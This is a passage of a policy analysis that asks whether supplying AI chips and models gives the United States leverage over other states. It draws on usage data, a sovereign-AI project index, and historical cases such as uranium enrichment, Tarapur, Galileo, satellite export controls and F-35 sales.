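Wang and Siler-Evans found that the link remained when they controlled for each country's earlier Chinese share and its political regime. They infer that economic factors mattered, not just alignment. But they measured regime by whether Freedom House rates a country free, partly free or not free. That puts Saudi Arabia, which buys American weapons, in the same category as Iran, which doesn't, so the test can't rule out a large effect of alignment. Availability may also matter. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in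 Russia, so Russians had a practical reason to use a Chinese service.

Wang and Siler-Evans also looked for other explanations. Chinese companies charged developers between a sixth and a quarter of American prices, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. The leading Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they supported. Chinese embassies made 401 announcements of AI cooperation and American embassies made 304, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that this affects ordinary users. They think quality had been the main barrier, and that people tried a Chinese model once one was good enough.

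The share moved quickly in both directions, which is the most useful result for judging whether access binds states. Users of a free website have little to lose by switching, so a 93% share does not mean the United States has bound their countries. American services kept most of their users because people preferred them.

Website visits also exclude the uses that matter most to companies and governments, such as phone apps, software that sends requests directly to a model, and models downloaded to private machines. Leaving out downloads probably understates the Chinese share. On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled about 16% of the text in August 2025, although the figures excluded newer ChatGPT models. Graylin and Rosenwasser's much higher figure for 2026 covers only the most-used models, so the two are not directly comparable, but Chinese models had clearly become more popular among developers.

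### What governments build

CNAS's index measures government effort rather than popular use. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article by consensusdrift, reports that an early version listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. The August update lists 184 projects in 67 countries, which produce 90% of the world's GDP outside the United States and China. Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, and each of these totals is higher than the total for all of 2024.

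Most of these efforts are small. Forty per cent of the 67 countries have a single project, and the ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment. The index is evidence that interest in sovereign AI is widespread, but not that dozens of states are close to having a substitute for American supply.

American companies take part in about half of all projects, and Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. But the share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, and such projects make up about half of those added since January 2026. Some of these may have undisclosed suppliers.

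National models also tend to be built on American ones. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama, though a state that stores its own copy of Llama is less dependent than one that rents access to a closed model. Chinese models, almost absent before 2025, now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

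By June 2026 governments were also backing 21 models trained from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS says fear of being cut off is one reason. Most of these models are small, but a small model can be enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

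### Why cause is hard to establish

The United States gives the best access to states it already trusts, so comparing states with and without access will exaggerate what access achieves. Suppose that 90% of favoured states side with the United States on AI, against 40% of the rest. Access would appear to add 50 percentage points, but if 85% of the favoured states already sided with the United States before they received it, and the others did not change, the effect is closer to 5. Comparing states by their tier under the Diffusion Rule would have this problem, because shared interests with the United States were one of BIS's criteria for the top tier.

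The licence requirement of November 2026 may allow a better comparison. Researchers could see whether Chinese contracts or domestic projects grow faster in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia than in neighbours that BIS did not add, such as the Philippines. But BIS chose the five countries because it thought chips were leaking from them, so they probably already had closer commercial ties with China, and researchers would have to account for that.

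Many programmes predate the June cut-off, which may have strengthened the case for them but did not start them. Britain and the EU announced their plans days before it, and the index's busiest half-year was the second half of 2025. In February 2026, CNAS (2026) wrote that many countries were hedging against the risk that Washington would change the rules or use their dependence as leverage. CNAS's figures stop in June 2026, so they capture little, if any, of the cut-off's effect.

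Earlier American moves could still have contributed. The surge in late 2025 followed the Diffusion Rule, but it also followed tariff disputes and DeepSeek's demonstration that a company with fewer chips could build a strong model. Governments have domestic motives as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the reasons for sovereign AI into national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. A government that wants a model that works well in its language might fund one even if it fully trusted Washington.

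Announcements also overstate what governments have done. CNAS includes stated intentions, signed contracts and money already spent in its investment totals, and warns that announced projects may be late or never happen. Malaysia's Ascend project had eight chips in operation when its backers were talking about 3,000. But states don't announce quiet decisions not to buy from Huawei, so public records may also understate how closely states are bound to the AI leader.

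The most awkward evidence is a purchase of American chips for a sovereign data centre, which can count as dependence or as hedging. South Korea's A.X K1, a model led by SK Telecom, is a good example. Its developers wanted to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models" and trained it on up to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips over about 73 days. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each piece of text. With 10 trillion tokens of training data, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

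6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations,

about a fiftieth of the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. South Korea now has a model that Washington can't withdraw, but it would need more Nvidia chips to train a much stronger successor.

Such purchases can be classified by the kind of cut-off they guard against. National clusters of Nvidia chips and Europe's planned gigafactories help against a sudden cut-off order like the one in June 2026, but do little against a long chip embargo. By this test, Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud gives less protection than the Korean project, because Oracle, an American company, runs it.

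### Which states moved which way

Wealthy allies such as Japan, Britain and the larger EU members join American groups and ask for better access, but they also pay for domestic compute and models. Few are turning to China. They are mostly hedging against a sudden loss of American services, and much of this spending goes to American chip companies.

States with large data-centre industries and Chinese customers have the most to lose from an exclusivity condition. Malaysia complies with rules on American chips because the penalties could affect its other exports, but it will not shut Chinese companies out. The Gulf states accepted more of Washington's conditions because they had fewer Chinese tenants to lose and were promised far more chips in return.

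India is large enough to make domestic capacity its main alternative. Poorer countries rarely are, and RAND's data suggest that their citizens are more willing to use Chinese services. The ten countries that entered CNAS's index in the first half of 2026 all have low or middle incomes. They include Pakistan, Ghana, the Philippines and Egypt, which builds on Qwen. Their programmes are small, so a cheap model they can download and keep may influence their choices more than an offer of 50,000 advanced chips.

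Membership of Pax Silica, an American group, is a poor guide to which models a state uses. Singapore and the Emirates are members, but both have national projects built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Kazakhstan, which was due to join in June 2026, had built a national model with help from a Chinese company.

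## What happened with earlier controlled technologies

The AI record covers less than two years, which is too short to show whether states that start looking for another supplier find one. The United States has controlled other technologies that foreign governments wanted, some of them for decades.

### Enriched uranium and the halt of 1974

Most nuclear reactors run on enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope they need has been raised from about 0.7% to 2 or 3%. In the early 1970s, according to GAO, the United States was the only country that enriched uranium for foreign customers on a large scale. A customer's government first had to sign a cooperation agreement that required safeguards against the fuel's use in weapons. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, a secret review from December 1974, explained that a reactor's need for regular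 refuelling helped to enforce these commitments. Supplying fuel also let the United States impose safeguards on reactors that other countries had built.

Then American capacity ran short. The government's three plants could fuel at most 320,000 megawatts of reactors, and by June 1974 customers had signed or requested contracts for 364,000. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the plants, stopped signing contracts on 9 June. In August it allocated the remaining capacity and ended long-term contracting because it wanted private companies to build the next plants, though none had committed to building one. Forty-five foreign requests received only conditional contracts, though President Nixon promised that the United States would supply the fuel in any event.

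The shortage also led the AEC to break a rule that foreign customers relied on. It had promised to serve everyone in order of application, and officials regarded this equal treatment as part of what made American supply dependable. Under a strict application of the rule, Western Europe would have received firm contracts for one of its 33 requests and Japan for 25 of its 27. Officials moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. During the suspension, the AEC also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them fuel. No customer could have avoided the suspension by behaving better, which was also true of the model cut-off of June 2026.

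Before the halt, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had already set up Urenco to enrich uranium, and France led a second consortium, Eurodif. In March 1974 the AEC's Brussels office reported little European interest in American contracts, partly because utilities hoped to buy from these two consortia. The halt came just as these utilities were reconsidering the European suppliers. Urenco's schedule had slipped, the oil crisis had sped up reactor plans, and utilities had rushed back to the AEC in June. The State Department review warned that delay was pushing customers towards other suppliers and that lost sales "would be difficult to regain".

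The United States began taking orders again about five years later, but by then Congress had passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which tightened the conditions for export licences. Between February and May 1979, customers ended American contracts for three German reactors and turned to European suppliers. According to a letter from the Department of Energy (1979), the utility behind the first cancellation doubted that an American export licence would arrive on time, but had no complaint about quality or production schedules. The cancellations surprised the department because its terms were very favourable to customers, according to a memo from the NRC, the nuclear regulator.

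By 1985 the American share of the world enrichment market had fallen to 47%, according to *Statement of David L. Bodde* (Bodde, 1985), testimony to Congress for the Congressional Budget Office. Price explains much of the fall. Urenco charged about $90 for a unit of enrichment work, and the United States charged $135. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needed about 100,000 units a year, so its owner could save $4.5 million annually by switching. There was also a glut, since the world's plants could produce 42 million units a year and demand in 1983 was under 18 million. Fear of dependence had helped cause the glut, because many countries, Bodde said, had invested in enrichment to gain more control over their energy supplies. He thought many buyers already committed to foreign suppliers would not return at any price.

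The dependence later reversed. Urenco held 31% of the world enrichment market at the end of 2013, according to Nuclear Monitor, and operated a plant in New Mexico. The Congressional Research Service's *The Front End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* counts that plant as the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States and puts its capacity at about a third of what American reactors need.

### India's Tarapur reactors

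India's case is an example of a supplier adding a condition after the sale. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to fuel two American-built reactors at Tarapur for thirty years, until 1993. In return, India accepted safeguards on the fuel and agreed to use no other country's enriched uranium there during that period.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974. A 1978 American law required customers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection if they wanted American fuel after September 1980. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement. The prime minister told the Lok Sabha (1978), the lower house of parliament, that Tarapur was the only Indian power station that needed enriched uranium. Washington therefore had little to bargain with when it demanded inspections of India's whole nuclear programme. President Carter pressed the point in person,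 but *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar, 2019) concludes that his diplomacy achieved little of substance.

As deliveries slowed, India asked for an assurance of uninterrupted supply. In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said Washington had formally replied that the agreement made an assurance unnecessary, but had informally let India know that further fuel would not come easily. Cutting off the fuel would put Washington's existing safeguards at risk. In 1980 a senior American official had warned Congress that if the United States refused the fuel, India would probably consider itself free of its own obligations and might then extract plutonium from the used American fuel.

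In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the fuel supply under the 1963 terms. France then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, and Rao told the upper house that India would not accept them from France either, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982). France still agreed that year to supply about 50,000 units of enrichment work annually, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. When the arrangement ended in 1993, France indicated that it might continue if India signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India did not sign. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* reports that Russia sent fuel in 2001 over American objections. Russia sent fuel again in 2006.

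India's refusal hurt its nuclear power program. One member of parliament said in 1982 that Tarapur was running at 40 to 50% of capacity, and for decades the country could buy little nuclear technology abroad. In 2008 the United States persuaded other exporting countries to lift their ban on nuclear trade with India. In return, India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its military sites closed. After thirty years, it had made part of the concession it had refused, in exchange for much more than fuel for two reactors. The Russian company TVEL won the next big contract covering Tarapur, worth $700 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian industry celebrates at home and away*.

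### GPS and Galileo

The United States let anyone use the Global Positioning System (GPS) for free and asked for nothing in return. But the American armed forces ran it, and until May 2000 they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. They could also deny the signal to a region in wartime.

The European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object that Galileo might interfere with a planned American military signal. EU governments approved the project three months later. In 2003 China agreed to put about €200 million into it.

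Washington then changed course and negotiated. Under an agreement of June 2004, Europe moved one of Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam it in a war zone without jamming their own, and both sides adopted a common civilian signal. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. This was a real assurance because it removed the means of breaking the promise, but Europe had already committed to Galileo. The system opened its first services in December 2016, seventeen years after the proposal and at a cost of billions of euros.

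Europe built Galileo although it had never lost access to GPS, and it kept using GPS afterwards. Most new phones receive both signals. When Galileo failed for several days in July 2019, users carried on with GPS and hardly noticed. China, which lost its role in Galileo, completed its own worldwide system, BeiDou, in 2020.

### Satellites without American parts

In 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of controlled weapons, after American manufacturers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Sending a foreign satellite with a listed American part to a third country then required the State Department's permission, and in practice such a satellite could not be sent to China for launch. Like the rule that covers chips made in Taiwan, this one applied to foreign products that relied on American technology.

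The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

How much business American companies lost is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, which campaigned against the rule, said that the American share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Another often-quoted estimate is that the American share of the market fell from 83% to 50% between 1999 and 2008. The first series starts four years before the rule, so it can't isolate the rule's effect. Orders are also so few that in a year with twenty, each one accounts for five percentage points. The telecoms crash of 2001 and better European products would have changed market shares anyway. The rule gave customers a reason to avoid American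 parts, but neither pair of figures shows how many avoided them for that reason.

The supposedly American-free satellites that Thales Alenia sold as a substitute turned out to contain American parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without licences, and some of those parts had ended up in the satellites. Thales Alenia gave up the product line. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the lighter Commerce Department controls but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

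### Fighter aircraft for Turkey and the Emirates

Turkey joined the F-35 fighter programme in 2002, made parts for the aircraft and planned to buy about 100. In 2017 it ordered S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. The United States objected that the missiles' radar could collect information on how to detect the F-35, and offered its own Patriot missiles instead. Turkey received the S-400 in July 2019, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme within days.

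Turkey had given way once before. It chose a Chinese air defence system in 2013 but cancelled the purchase two years later, after NATO allies objected. By 2017 its government trusted Washington much less, mainly because of American support for Kurdish forces in Syria and suspicions after the 2016 coup attempt.

Turkey would not give up the Russian missiles it already owned to regain access to the F-35, and it looked for aircraft elsewhere. It ordered 20 Typhoons from Britain in October 2025 and is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in February 2024 on American engines. But Turkey was willing to trade a single, specific decision for a specific reward from Washington. Its parliament approved Sweden's entry into NATO in January 2024, and within days the US government approved the sale of 40 F-16s.

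The Emirates turned down a similar demand before they had bought anything. In 2020 the first Trump administration agreed to sell them 50 F-35s as part of a $23 billion package. The Biden administration wanted the Emirates to remove Huawei from their mobile network and accept limits on how they could use the aircraft. In December 2021 Abu Dhabi suspended the talks, citing cost and restrictions on its sovereignty. It had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France earlier that month, though it had been discussing the Rafale for years.

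G42 gave up its own Huawei equipment just over two years later, but one company's data centres are much cheaper to refit than a national phone network. Abu Dhabi also had a good French substitute for the F-35, while G42 had no good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

| Case | What the state depended on | American condition | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European utilities | Almost all enrichment | Safeguards; stricter licences from 1978 | Bought from Urenco and Eurodif | US share under half 11 years after the halt |
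| India | Fuel for two reactors | Inspection of all nuclear sites, added in 1978 | Refused; France took over supply | 4 years from the new law to the French agreement |
| Europe, navigation | A free military-run signal | None | Built Galileo, kept GPS | 17 years |
| Satellite makers | American parts | Permission to re-export; no Chinese launch | Designed the parts out, or tried to | 8 years to Chinasat 6B |
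| Turkey | The F-35 | Give up Russian missiles | Refused; other aircraft | No equivalent after 6 years |
| Emirates | F-35s not yet delivered | Huawei out; limits on use | Ordered French fighters | Same month; delivery takes years |

### What the statistical studies find

These cases are well known partly because they went badly, so studies of many cases are a useful check. *Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) examines 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to change another government's behavior. It uses a logit model to estimate how each of sixteen factors changed the odds of success. Attempts did better when the United States offered promises or rewards, when it wanted a change in the other government's foreign policy, when that government was civilian, and when the United States supplied more of the country's arms. They also did better in the first half of the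 Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

Turkey's F-16s and India's refusal both fit this pattern. The results don't prove that rewards work better than threats, because officials may have offered rewards in easy cases and kept threats for hard ones.

More supply does not reliably bring more cooperation. *Bang for the Buck?* used records of events between the United States and countries receiving its military aid from 1990 to 2004, and found that more aid was generally associated with less cooperation. Washington might give more aid to difficult governments, so the study used models designed to separate the effect of aid from the reasons for giving it. It attributes the result to reverse leverage, in which a government that knows Washington needs it can take the aid and ignore Washington's requests. *Arms for influence?* reaches a similar conclusion from case studies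 of American arms sales, in which the weaker partners got more resources by treating any reluctance to supply them as disloyalty.

*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, uses the archives of six supplier countries to study how Iraq (1958–1982) and Pakistan (1947–1981) responded to several supply cutoffs. It argues that a client's response depends on whether it has another source and whether it believes the supplier cares about its security. A client with another source diversifies if it distrusts its supplier and uses the alternative to bargain if it trusts it. A client without another source gives in if it trusts its supplier and endures the shortage if it doesn't. On this account, Turkey in 2019 had lost trust in its supplier, so its lack of an equivalent aircraft was not enough to make it yield.

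The breadth of a restriction also affects whether a buyer changes suppliers. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists spare parts, training, maintenance and compatibility with existing equipment among the costs of changing arms suppliers. A buyer will seldom take on those costs to escape a narrow condition, but under a complete embargo it has to if it won't change its behaviour.

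Studies of trade look at influence without explicit conditions. Flores-Macías and Kreps studied China's trade with Africa and Latin America from 1992 to 2006 and found that countries that traded more with China voted more like it on foreign policy questions at the United Nations. According to The Journalist's Resource, this contradicted earlier work, including Robert Ross's 2006 finding that economic cooperation did not bring votes closer together. Later research on African countries found that more trade with China was associated with voting more like the United States on most subjects, though not on human rights.

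Cause is hard to establish here too, since friendly countries trade more. Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2024), in *International Friends and Enemies*, dealt with this by studying China's emergence in the world economy and the falling cost of air travel, neither of which any pair of governments had arranged between themselves. In both cases, closer economic ties caused closer political ones. *International Power* (2025) adds that politics can also affect economic ties. It measures one country's power over another by how unequally they depend on each other's goods, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace, and predicts that a change in political alignment will alter how much of this power states try to build up.

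This evidence supports Hirschman's view that generous trade creates influence. But a government sacrifices little with a vote at the United Nations, and none of these trade studies tested whether a state would give up another supplier.

### Which conditions states accepted

States mostly accepted conditions that applied to the product itself and were known before purchase. Dozens of governments agreed to safeguards on American nuclear fuel in return for long supply contracts. India kept to the terms of its 1963 agreement with the United States for years and was still defending them in 1982, after Washington had abandoned its own obligations.

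States resisted when Washington added a demand later or asked for much more than it was withholding. Washington did both with India. Turkey also faced a later demand, to give up the Russian S-400 air defence system, which arrived after Turkey had spent seventeen years in the F-35 programme. American officials could fairly say, though, that Turkey had changed the situation by buying the system.

Doubt about supply led customers to seek substitutes even when nobody had demanded anything of them, as with Galileo and the German utilities. The substitutes were slow to arrive and often worse, and at first they mostly supplemented American supply. Once they existed, their customers did not return to American suppliers just because Washington improved its terms. The 2007 assurance on GPS might have mattered a great deal if Washington had given it in 1998.

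Governments were more likely to comply while they had no alternative, unless they thought the issue vital. Exclusivity was hardest to obtain from states that had already installed the rival's product or had another seller ready to supply them.

### Where AI is different

Urenco had to match a product that did not change, since reactors needed uranium enriched to 2 or 3% in 1974 and still did a decade later. A rival chip designer has to match products that improve every year. If a substitute for Nvidia took as long as Galileo did, more than four generations of chips would pass out of frontier training before it was ready, at Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years per generation. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* podcast that the controls on China become more punishing over time because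 being six months behind becomes a greater disadvantage. That holds for states that want to train leading models. A state that only needs AI for everyday services is more like a 1970s utility, because a supplier that meets its standard once can keep it as a customer.

A cut-off also takes effect faster for AI models than for reactor fuel. A typical reactor refuels every 18 months, according to the *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), so even a utility with no stockpile had some time to find another supplier. Users of Anthropic's two models had no such time when they were cut off in June 2026.

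The American government owned the uranium enrichment plants and could decide not to expand them. Today's chips and models are made by private companies, which want foreign customers and lobby for permission to serve them. These companies would be unlikely to leave a profitable market without new capacity for five years, as Washington did after 1974. But a company cannot promise what its government will do, so its contract gives a foreign ministry less assurance than Nixon gave European utilities. The company may also fail commercially. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the leading AI developers' heavy borrowing and treat market forces as a threat to supply alongside government orders.

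No buyer in the earlier cases could copy the product. India needed France's enrichment plants to replace American fuel, and Europe had to launch satellites to replace GPS. The long delay in finding a replacement protected American influence. That delay has almost disappeared for AI models because open-weight models can be downloaded, but it remains for chips. Governments that hope to design their own chips but rely on American tools to make them could face the same problem as the makers of the "American-free" satellite.
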